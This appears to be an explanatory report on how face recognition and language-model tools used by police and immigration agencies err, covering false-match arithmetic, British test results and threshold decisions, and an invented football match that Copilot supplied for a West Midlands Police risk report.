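# Whether Unreliable AI Tools for Government Surveillance and Targeting Do More Harm When They Fail or When They Work

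## The question and the two meanings of "work"

Police forces, immigration agencies and armed forces use software to establish who a person is, where they live and what their legal status is. Officers rely on the answers when they decide whom to stop, arrest, deport or strike. Face recognition, the best-known example, compares a photograph of an unknown face with stored photographs of people whose names the government already has. *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* (Laperruque, 2025) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people inside the United States, began using face recognition in the field, rather than only in the office, in 2025. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE planned to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

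Critics of these tools agree that they are dangerous but disagree about whether the danger comes from the tools failing or working. Gerchick and Cagle (2024) give both reasons in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They call face recognition "dangerous if it's inaccurate" and "also dangerous even if it could hypothetically be perfectly accurate", because a government with a perfect tool could follow people from home to a protest or to the doctor. A few weeks earlier, the ACLU (2024) had called the technology "dangerous both when it fails and when it functions" in a comment to two federal departments.

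Other writers rank the two dangers. Ciaramella's *No Facial Recognition Tech for Cops* (2021), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, says that "a sloppy panopticon is almost as dangerous as an effective one". (A panopticon is a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate.) The word "almost" implies that the effective one is slightly more dangerous. Taper's *Facial Recognition Is Getting a Lot More Invasive Under Trump* goes further and suggests that a perfectly accurate system could be the worst possibility under an administration willing to ignore court orders.

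The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns against federal power, warns that inaccuracy "isn't the best argument to use against facial recognition", because the technology will improve and leave opponents who relied on its errors without an argument. Some of that improvement has already happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes modern systems as potentially highly accurate in controlled settings such as passport checks, though they are less reliable with images such as a grainy photograph of a man in a hood.

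By contrast, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics of AI, like its sellers, tend to assume that it works as advertised, and that anyone who fears a system will work too well must first show that it works at all. Its cases date from 2012 to 2021, so the argument has less force against today's best face search systems. It still applies to any tool that nobody has tested under the conditions in which officers use it.

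### Two senses of "work"

A surveillance tool can "work" by producing correct output, as when the name on the officer's screen belongs to the person standing there. It can also "work" by getting the agency what it wants, such as a lead, a confession, a deportation or a quieter street. People on both sides of the dispute switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew this distinction for an older technology. It separated the polygraph's validity, its ability to tell lies from truth, from its utility, its power to draw out admissions and deter misconduct. Utility depends only on people believing the machine will catch them. The Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces confessions more readily than an inert box that the examinee believes is a polygraph. But it expected proof of invalidity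 to reduce the polygraph's utility in the long run, as people stopped believing in it. A face scan on an officer's phone may not lose its effect this way, because the effect depends on the officer's readiness to act on the result, whatever the person being scanned believes.

Agencies have continued with tools that failed in the first sense. New York's transit authority ran a face recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent, and Raji and colleagues note that the program moved forward anyway. The Tenth Amendment Center (2020) quoted Detroit's police chief, James Craig, as estimating that the city's software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers used it alone. Craig added that department policy forbade this. His position is coherent, because a list of mostly wrong candidates can still help a detective who checks every one.

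An unreliable tool is much harder to defend when nobody checks its results. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, reported that ICE officials told him they treat a match from Mobile Fortify, their face search app, as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. This is one congressman's account, and Laperruque points out that such a practice would break the Department of Homeland Security's own policy. If the account is right, a false match leads to the same detention as a true one, so the agency gets a detainee even when the software fails. Some critics conclude that certain agencies do not care whether a match is correct.

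So a critic who says that a tool does not work and an official who says that it does may both be right.

### The tools and their vocabulary

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes face search in three steps. The software detects a face in an image, turns its features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares that template with others to produce a similarity score, which measures how closely two faces resemble each other. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, while a police search compares a face with every photograph in a database. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning People’s Faces on the Street* describes a video from what appears to be Chicago, in which a Border Patrol officer stops a boy who has no ID and asks a colleague, "can you do facial?" The colleague turns the boy towards the sun, holds a phone over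 his face for a couple of seconds, reads the screen and asks him to confirm his name. Stanley (2025), in *Face Recognition and the ‘Trump Terror’*, puts the number of images behind Mobile Fortify at 200 million.

Live watchlist cameras apply the same comparison to everyone who walks past, checking each face against a list of people the authorities want.

Record matching joins entries from separate databases that seem to concern one person, such as a driver's licence, a border crossing and an immigration application, which attaches an address or a legal status to a name. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE is building a shared layer of data and AI across its enforcement systems, with 12 AI applications already deployed. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) describes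 mass analysis of voter data and plans to feed the results into ELITE, an enforcement system from Palantir. Even when the software works correctly, the records it uses can be wrong. Stanley cites a 2019 ruling in which a federal court found ICE's databases too unreliable to establish probable cause, the level of evidence that American law requires for an arrest.

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to write summaries, labels and answers. An agency can use one to summarize a case file or sort tips from the public, but false statements in its output can be worded as confidently as true ones.

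In this report, the gallery is the set of stored photographs against which a new photograph is compared. A false match is a result, from a search of faces or records, that identifies someone other than the person sought. The ACLU points out that when the person sought is not in the gallery, every result is a false match. A miss is a search that fails to return the person sought although that person is in the database. A wrong identification is any result that attaches a name, address or legal status to the wrong person, whether or not anyone acts on it.

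The threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match. Lowering it produces fewer misses and more false matches, and raising it does the reverse. The choice of threshold can therefore decide whether a tool looks good or bad. When the ACLU of Northern California tested Amazon's software, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in a set of arrest photographs. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that defends face recognition, objected in *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* (2019) that the testers had set the threshold at 80 percent instead of 99. The objection is reasonable, but police do not always apply a high threshold in practice. The Michigan State Police configured its system to return 243 candidates for every search, however low their scores.

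The base rate is how common the people sought are among those searched or scanned. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 passengers, ten of whom are on a watchlist, and the software flags nine of those ten and one in every hundred of the other passengers. Of the roughly 109 people flagged, about 100 are not on the watchlist. If 1,000 of the passengers were on the list, the same software would flag 900 of them and only 90 others. The same problem arises in screening for spies at nuclear laboratories, where the National Research Council expected that a polygraph strict enough to catch most spies would implicate hundreds, perhaps thousands, of loyal employees for each spy.

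Low base rates also make it hard to judge a system that finds no matches. In February the UK Border Force scanned thousands of passengers on the Dublin–Holyhead ferry route against a list of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders, and INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* reports that it got no matches. That result doesn't show whether the cameras missed someone on the list or nobody on it was aboard, in which case the software was right every time and the agency still caught no one.

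Corroboration is evidence that points to the same person as the software's result but does not depend on that result. Many American police departments require it, at least on paper. Dermot Shea, then New York's police commissioner, put the rule this way: "A facial recognition match is merely a lead; it is not probable cause." If a witness picks out the photograph that the software supplied, that identification may not be independent, because the witness may be responding to the same resemblance that caused the software's error.

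### Four outcomes

An agency searching for someone may find the right person for a legitimate purpose. In 2019 a man shot and killed three people at a house in Detroit. Police used face recognition on video from a nearby gas station, along with other investigative methods, to help identify a suspect, who faced three murder charges. The example comes from *Facial Recognition*, a collection of successes from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, but few opponents of the technology would say that the police should not have looked for the shooter.

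An agency may also correctly identify someone for an illegitimate purpose. The ACLU of Wisconsin says that agents in Minneapolis and Chicago used the Mobile Fortify app on peaceful protesters and on legal observers, who record what officers do at protests. If the app returned their correct names, accuracy tests would not reveal a problem.

Or it finds the wrong person, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shoplifting he had not committed.

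Finally, it can miss the person it is looking for. This can happen before any comparison takes place, because the software cannot match a face it has not detected. In a 2025 study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, some systems built on older methods detected the faces of 99.7 percent of lighter-skinned subjects but only about 76 percent of darker-skinned ones in certain realistic scenarios.

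The outcomes can overlap. A search that returns a stranger when the suspect's photograph is in the gallery is both a miss and a false match. The outcomes also don't cover everyone the tools affect, because a person the software correctly doesn't match may still end up on file. Stanley quotes a program document under which Customs and Border Protection keeps non-match photographs, including those of citizens.

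The line between legitimate and illegitimate purposes is the least settled part of the scheme. It depends on law and politics, and can't be found by measuring the software. Almost everyone counts the arrest of an innocent man as a harm. But when a scan correctly identifies someone who has lived in the country for twenty years without permission, an ICE official sees a legitimate use of the tool and many of the agency's critics see an illegitimate one.

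### What "more dangerous" could measure

Deciding whether failure or success does more harm requires a method of counting harm, and the possible methods do not all favour the same answer.

One could count the people harmed. A faulty automated rule can harm many people because it runs on every file. Michigan's MIDAS system, which looked for unemployment benefit fraud, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Far fewer wrongful arrests after a face search are known, but others may not have come to light. Nobody keeps a comparable count of people whom the government identified correctly but should have left alone.

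Severity and reversibility are separate matters. A wrong name may lead to a five-minute stop on the pavement for one person and deportation for another. Brian Russell, whom MIDAS flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. By then, correcting the file could not undo what had happened. A protester who has been correctly identified in a database cannot even challenge the entry as a mistake.

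The harm also falls unequally. In January 2024 the ACLU wrote that every publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States from a false face match had been of a Black person. Unequal error rates partly explain this, but police also use the searches unequally. All 129 searches that Detroit police ran in 2020 were of Black people, and a perfect algorithm would not have changed that.

The effect on political freedom is the hardest to measure. *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, a civil rights coalition's statement published by New America, argues that greater accuracy would leave the basic problem in place, because face recognition extends the power of police forces that have used surveillance to silence dissent. The harms it describes include a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear being watched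 or punished. Such an effect leaves few records, and its causes are difficult to separate. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes an immigration campaign in Minnesota in which agents scanned faces with Mobile Fortify and frightened residents stayed home for weeks. Citing Human Rights Watch, it reports that residents feared the agents' violence. How much the face scans added to that fear is unknown.

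## How a face search names the wrong person

A face search starts with a photograph that engineers call the probe. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), on a test of the British interior ministry's police software, lists security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as the usual sources of probes. British police compare probes with about 19 million custody photographs, taken of people they detain, in the shared Police National Database. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

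### From photograph to candidate list

The software can fail at the first step, finding the face. The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The program couldn't find the eyes in some photographs, and in others it produced a false match because it had picked up a small face in the background. The testers marked the eyes by hand in 28 photographs that gave odd results like these.

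Officers can also spoil a probe image by editing it. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) mentions a police officer who copied facial features from sharper images and pasted them onto a poor photograph of a suspect before searching. Such a search may be partly for someone other than the suspect.

The template is a list of numbers. Developers train the software so that photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The software then scores how similar the probe's list is to the list for every photograph in the gallery. The open-source program that Cuellar and colleagues tested treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between them, rating two faces as more alike when the angle is smaller.

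A high score doesn't prove that two photographs show the same person. The volunteers in the British test included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, because each twin's own photograph was in the gallery and scored higher. But the twins' scores against each other were in the normal range for two photographs of the same person. If only one twin had been in the gallery, a search for the other would probably have returned the wrong twin.

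Finally, the software sorts the gallery by score and shortens the list using two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory assumed a maximum of 200 candidates, though it noted that police lists may be shorter. In Britain a trained operator then looks through the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

The software ranks photographs by resemblance, so a search with no threshold for resemblance returns a list even when the person sought is absent. This is still an accepted way to search. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the American standards agency that runs the best-known tests of these programs, calls a search with no threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". An investigator using a search with no threshold has to be willing to reject everyone on the list.

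In the British test, with no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in the gallery, but it would also have returned a stranger in nearly every search for people whose photographs weren't. An officer with a picture of an unknown shoplifter usually can't tell whether that person is in the gallery.

### Why a large gallery produces more false matches

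A threshold removes most strangers from the list, but how many remain depends on how many comparisons the software makes. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and let N be the number of photographs in the gallery. A search for someone who is not in the gallery makes N comparisons, all between different people, so it returns about fN false candidates on average.

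The chance that a single comparison does not produce a false match is 1 − f. The chance that none of the N comparisons produces one is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false candidate is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose that f, the chance that a single comparison produces a false match, is one in a million. Cuellar and colleagues quote this rate for face recognition on high-quality images, compared with 0.1 percent for fingerprints, which is a thousand times higher, and about 1 percent for firearms. But a search of 19 million photographs makes 19 million comparisons, so if the person isn't in any of them, the search returns about 19 false candidates on average, and the chance that it returns none is roughly one in 180 million. With the 200 million images behind ICE's Mobile Fortify app, the average would be 200. For a search of 19 million photographs to have only a one in a thousand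 chance of returning any false candidate, f would have to be about one in 19 billion.

These figures don't predict what a search of the Police National Database would return. The formula treats every comparison as independent and equally likely to go wrong, but a woman of 25 resembles other young women more than she resembles old men, so false matches are concentrated on some faces. A gallery can also hold several photographs of one person, so 19 false candidates may be fewer than 19 people. And f depends on the agency's settings as well as the software, since raising the threshold lowers it. Still, the arithmetic shows that a police force can learn very little from an error rate per comparison without multiplying it by the size of the gallery.

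### The test of the British police software

Testers therefore prefer to count whole searches. The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one candidate. The hit rate is how often a search for someone who is in the gallery returns the right person.

The National Physical Laboratory measured both with photographs of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and some were police cadets under 18. Each volunteer posed for custody-style pictures and for ordinary phone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and nearly all took selfies. The testers added about 180,000 real custody photographs to the gallery, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. They then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who weren't. They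 used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the version that the Police National Database uses.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive identification rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
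| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for an absent Black person was more than a hundred times as likely to return a stranger as a search for an absent white person. Almost all of the difference came from Black women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent. The rate also varied by age, from 0.1 percent for people 42 and over to between 2 and 5 percent for younger groups.

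The sample was small to divide by race and sex. The figure for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 15 percent. Even the low end is far above the 0.1 percent rate for white women, but the gap between Black and Asian people could be due to chance.

A threshold of 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but it also produced more misses, at rates that differed by race. The software failed to return 13 percent of the Black volunteers who were in the gallery, 9 percent of the white ones and 2 percent of the Asian ones. A miss helps someone who has committed a crime and hurts a victim whose attacker the police fail to find.

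When this kind of search returns a false match, it is someone in the gallery who looks like the person in the probe and usually shares their sex and ethnicity. The National Physical Laboratory worked out who those people would be if the probes had the same demographic mix as recent arrests in England and Wales. In the arrest figures it used, about 10 percent of the people arrested were Black and 83 percent were white. At a threshold of 0.7, about 25 percent of the first-ranked false candidates would be Black and 43 percent would be white.

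That list also depends on whom the police search for. In the laboratory's examples, changing the mix of people in the probe photos could alter the mix of false candidates more than the software's bias did. A police force that searched mainly for Black suspects would get mainly Black false candidates even from unbiased software.

### How often a returned candidate is the right person

An officer looking at a result needs to know something that neither rate gives directly: the chance that the candidate on the screen is the person in the photograph. Let p be the share of searches whose subject is in the gallery, T the hit rate and F the false positive identification rate. Out of all searches, a share pT returns the right person and a share (1 − p)F returns a stranger. So the chance that a returned candidate is right is:

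pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If T is 0.9 and p is 0.05, which are assumed values and not measurements, then 50 of every 1,000 searches are for people in the gallery, and the software finds 45 of them. If F is 5.5 percent, the rate for Black people at a threshold of 0.8, the other 950 searches return about 52 strangers, and a returned candidate is right about 46 percent of the time. If F is 0.04 percent, the rate for white people at the same threshold, fewer than one of those 950 searches returns a stranger, and a returned candidate is right about 99 percent of the time. Two officers could therefore use the same software at the same setting, and only one would have good reason to trust the candidates it returns.

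The answer depends heavily on p, as the following results show. All of them assume a hit rate of 0.9.

| False positive identification rate | p = 2% | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (white) | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 4.0% (Asian) | 31% | 54% | 96% |
| 5.5% (Black) | 25% | 46% | 94% |
| 9.9% (Black women) | 16% | 32% | 90% |

A figure from Scotland suggests that low values of p are realistic. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2 percent. This match rate is only a rough guide to p, because some of the searches used a separate database of child abuse images and officers may have missed people who were in the gallery. But p is unlikely to be as high as one half unless the searches missed nearly everyone who was in the gallery.

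The formula is a simplification. It counts a search as right if the right person is anywhere on the list, so any particular face on a long list is less likely to be right. It also uses one hit rate and one p for every group, but police have arrested a larger share of some groups than of others, which would make p higher for those groups and narrow the gap between groups.

It also uses values of F from a test on a gallery of 180,000 photographs, but the Police National Database has about a hundred times as many. At that size, the formula for false matches would raise the overall rate at a threshold of 0.8 from 2.7 percent to about 94 percent. That is surely too high, because false matches are concentrated on certain faces, but the real rate is likely to be well above the 2.7 percent in the test.

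### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

British police chiefs have already tried a stricter setting, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. In September 2024 the chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the month after ordering it.

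The higher threshold would have made the police miss real suspects if most of the missing results were correct, but the test gives some reason to doubt that they were. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the test's hit rate only from 99 to 92 percent, while the police's actual change cut the number of searches that returned a possible match by three quarters. Either most of the missing candidates were strangers, or the police were using much worse photographs than the test did, or both. Worse photographs would have pushed the scores of correct matches below the new threshold. The figures that Wilding and Boffey report don't separate correct candidates from wrong ones, so forces could see that they had fewer leads but not whether they had fewer good ones.

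The police defend the searches by saying that a candidate is only a lead and that trained people check it. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database. But nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match, and forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

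The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold the police used. The Home Office says the hit rate at that threshold was over 99 percent, and in the laboratory's table only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach that level. If both hit rates measure the same thing, the police used a threshold at which the false positive identification rate for Black women was around 10 percent or more.

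Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

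### The replacement software

The bias is specific to the program used. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's software had reached version 5.9 while the police were still using 5.5, and the company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes an earlier laboratory test of a different program, which found no difference between groups in searches of stored photographs.

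The Home Office has chosen a program from the company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and number of searches. Idemia's program ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. Its scores run on a different scale from Cognitec's. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave a hit rate of 100 percent and a false positive identification rate of zero for every group.

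Outside that gap, the program again made errors. At a threshold of 2,010, when it searched for people who were not in the gallery, it returned a stranger in 5 percent of searches overall, 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women. With so few volunteers, the differences by sex and ethnicity could have been due to chance, but the difference by age was statistically significant. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, the program missed about 10 percent of the Black women who were in the gallery and 5 percent of the Black men.

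The choice of threshold can still cause harm even with a better program. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the laboratory's evidence will guide the settings, but that police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". A force that wanted more leads could lower the threshold again. The clear gap between right and wrong scores might also shrink in a gallery of 19 million photographs, because a hundred times as many strangers make a close resemblance more likely.

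The Home Office planned to try the new program in early 2026. In November 2026 police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so the people in them could still be falsely matched.

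### What poor photographs do

Both British tests used good photographs. The photographers retook phone pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, and the eyes in each face were about 200 pixels apart. Police photographs are often dark, blurred and taken from above or the side.

Cuellar and colleagues tested how image quality affects a face search. They used software to generate 50,000 faces of people who don't exist, which let them degrade images of the same face gradually and change its pose. They drew a gallery of 167 faces and searched it with another 167 pictures, of which 83 showed someone in the gallery and 84 did not. They repeated this 256 times. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time, and kept the match threshold that the face recognition program's developers recommend.

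Poor photographs mainly produced misses. Blur and low resolution reduced accuracy the most, and the highest miss rate in the experiment was about 20 times the highest false match rate. False matches were most common when the photograph was close to its original quality and became rarer as quality fell, although low contrast or too much brightness could still produce many. This is probably because a degraded photograph looks less like everyone, including the person it shows, so fewer scores pass the threshold. Cuellar and colleagues worry that false matches are most likely with clear photographs, which investigators are least likely to question.

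Error rates differed by race and sex here too. False match rates tended to be higher for Black people, especially Black women, and were often lowest for white men. As image quality fell, these gaps narrowed, but the gaps in missed matches widened, with misses rising most for women and for Black and Asian people.

The finding that bad photographs reduce false matches holds only if the threshold stays fixed, and police don't always keep it fixed. Some software returns a set number of candidates however low their scores, as the Michigan State Police's system did when it returned 243 candidates. A blurred photograph then gets as long a list as a clear one, but the right person is less likely to be on it. Lowering the threshold to find more correct matches for poor photographs also returns more of the wrong people. In either case, a poor photograph can produce a false match instead of a miss.

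Cuellar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that face recognition, even at its worst in their experiment, was more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, and that it can be useful if validated and regulated. Their results are good evidence of which way each kind of damage shifts the errors, but weaker evidence of how many errors the police should expect, because a stranger's face has very few chances to match in a gallery of 167 synthetic faces.

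### Why test scores don't carry over to the street

Sellers and police forces usually quote scores much higher than this would suggest. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, report that the best programs reach 99.95 percent accuracy in standard evaluations, and that the most influential of these, NIST's, uses galleries of up to 12 million faces. These scores are real achievements, but a police force can't work out from a single accuracy figure how often a search for someone who isn't in the gallery will return a stranger. It needs the false positive identification rate for its own threshold and gallery size.

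Canmetin and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute give three reasons why the test scores don't transfer to the street. One is that most of the test images are police mugshots, and the 14 percent that now come from webcams at service desks show people sitting still, indoors and close to the camera. Images from the street can include sunglasses, rain, crowds and faces in profile.

Their second reason is scale, since some programs search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. This objection is stronger against the National Physical Laboratory's test than against NIST's, because NIST's gallery is much closer in size to the British database.

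Finally, the people in the tests may differ from the people the police search for. Canmetin and colleagues point to a British laboratory test of live cameras that included too few teenagers and no children under 12, although people have complained about police stopping schoolchildren after camera alerts. The Cognitec test also included nobody under 12, and at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was much higher for volunteers under 42 than for older ones.

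The size of the gap between laboratory and street performance remains uncertain. Canmetin and colleagues argue that it is significant, but say that research on real use is missing because it is so hard for outsiders to do. Street conditions don't always produce many false matches. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that live cameras in a trial at London rail stations scanned more than 500,000 faces and made one false match. Live cameras usually compare faces with a watchlist far shorter than a national database, which keeps fN small.

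Searches of stored photographs lack that advantage, and the people who run them can make them less reliable. Bot Mutiny describes how inspectors found that British users had uploaded blurred probe images, and probe images with several faces in them, to the national database.

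## What language models do in policing and immigration enforcement, and how they err

Immigration agencies and police forces mostly use language models for clerical work, such as shortening, sorting and copying out documents that someone would otherwise have to read in full. Because a language model writes new text, its output can contain an address or an event that appears in no record, whereas a face search can return only photographs already in the gallery.

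### What the models write for ICE

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, publishes an inventory of its uses of AI. One entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, describes a Palantir tool that ICE has used since May 2025 on tips the public submits online. For each tip, a commercial language model writes a short summary and recommends a case category from a fixed list. An analyst reads the summary before the details, and the category helps the team find urgent tips sooner.

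The summary is in English whatever language the tip was in. An analyst who doesn't read Spanish, for example, sees the model's English summary of a Spanish tip first, and has to click a button to translate the full description.

DHS rates the tip tool "not high-impact", meaning that its output isn't a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rating is fair if analysts read every tip in full soon after it arrives. But if tips come in faster than analysts can read them, the recommended category helps determine whom ICE investigates first.

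A second entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, covers ELITE, which ICE has used since June 2025. The model extracts addresses from warrants and rap sheets (records of a person's arrests and convictions) and puts them into a standard format. Officers in ICE's deportation branch review the resulting leads, decide which to act on, and share those with other offices. The addresses also go into a map on which officers choose targets.

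DHS at first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it wasn't. Its reasons are that the model only extracts addresses, that officers validate them, and that enforcement decisions rest on the whole investigation. But the address determines where officers go, even though it doesn't determine whether anyone is deportable. If it's wrong, the people who live there have to deal with armed officers who expect to find someone else.

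Both tools rely on human review to catch errors, but this conflicts with the reason for buying them. DHS says ELITE reduces the time officers spend extracting addresses by hand. An officer who checked every address against the original warrant would catch most of the errors but lose much of the time saved.

DHS classifies 35 law enforcement uses of AI as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), and neither of these tools is among them. ICE's real-time translation service does have the rating, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE uses it in immigration interviews. A mistranslated answer in an interview could go on record as the person's own statement.

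### Four kinds of error

A summary can omit a qualification. Suppose a woman writes to the tip line that her neighbour may have overstayed his visa, that she heard this from a man who owes the neighbour money, and that she isn't sure it's true. The summary "neighbour has overstayed visa" turns a rumour into a statement of fact without inventing any detail. A tired clerk could make the same mistake, but one model summarizes every tip, so if it tends to omit doubts, it will omit them throughout the files.

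A fabrication is a false statement that the model presents as fact. Language models produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. A warrant usually contains a complete address, so if the house number is illegible, the model may supply a plausible one instead of leaving a gap.

A model can also merge two people's records. A warrant may mention the person wanted, a co-defendant, a victim and the owner of a house that police searched. If the model lists the co-defendant's address as the wanted person's, the address still comes from a genuine document, and an officer who looks it up will find that it exists and that someone with a criminal case once lived there. Of the four kinds of error, this one most directly produces a wrong identification, because it attaches a real person's home to someone else's name.

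Finally, a model can choose the wrong label. ICE's tip tool can't make up a category, because DHS has restricted it to a list, but it can pick the wrong one. If it labels a complaint about late wages as human trafficking, investigators may target a restaurant owner who is only a bad employer. Victims wait for help when it labels a real trafficking report as a wage complaint. Like a missed match in a face search, that second mistake is hard to discover because nobody is looking for it.

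### Why a wrong sentence is harder to notice than a wrong face

A face search gives the investigator a photograph to compare with the probe image, and usually a similarity score, but a language model's summary usually has no score. ELITE is a partial exception, because it uses "confidence scores", according to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain*. Such a score helps with the errors described here only if it accounts for the chance that the model misread the document, because an address can come from a recent and reliable record and still belong to the wrong person.

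A language model's summary can also hide the poor quality of its source, because a summary of a confused, badly spelled tip can be as fluent as a summary of a clear one. In face recognition, by contrast, an investigator can see that a probe image is dark and blurred, and may trust the candidate matches less.

Errors in text also spread more easily. An analyst may paste a summary into a case file, and a second officer may rely on that file when requesting a warrant. Nothing in the pasted text shows that a model wrote it or that the original tip was heavily hedged. A face match can lose its origin too, but only if an officer leaves out the search and writes just that police "identified" a suspect, whereas a summary can lose its origin simply by being copied.

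A language model's summary is in one respect easier to check than a face match. The original tip or warrant normally still exists, and a reader can compare it with the summary in a few minutes, whereas looking longer at two blurred faces won't settle whether they belong to the same person. Most errors in summaries are therefore easy to correct once someone suspects them.

### An invented football match

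The clearest documented fabrication is a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, cited it as one piece of evidence in a written risk report before Aston Villa played the Israeli club in the city on 6 November 2025. The force gave the report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which considers the safety of public events, and the authorities barred Maccabi's supporters from attending.

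HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, investigated at the Home Secretary's request. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, someone from the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told both the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force used no AI tools for the report. He later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Copilot was the source, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*, the Home Secretary said that one of Guildford's officers had contradicted his denial.

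Guildford's denials show how easily people can lose track of where a model's output came from. The false match passed from a search result into a police document, and then to the body advising on the event. Guildford, as head of the force, then defended that document to Parliament without correctly explaining where its contents came from.

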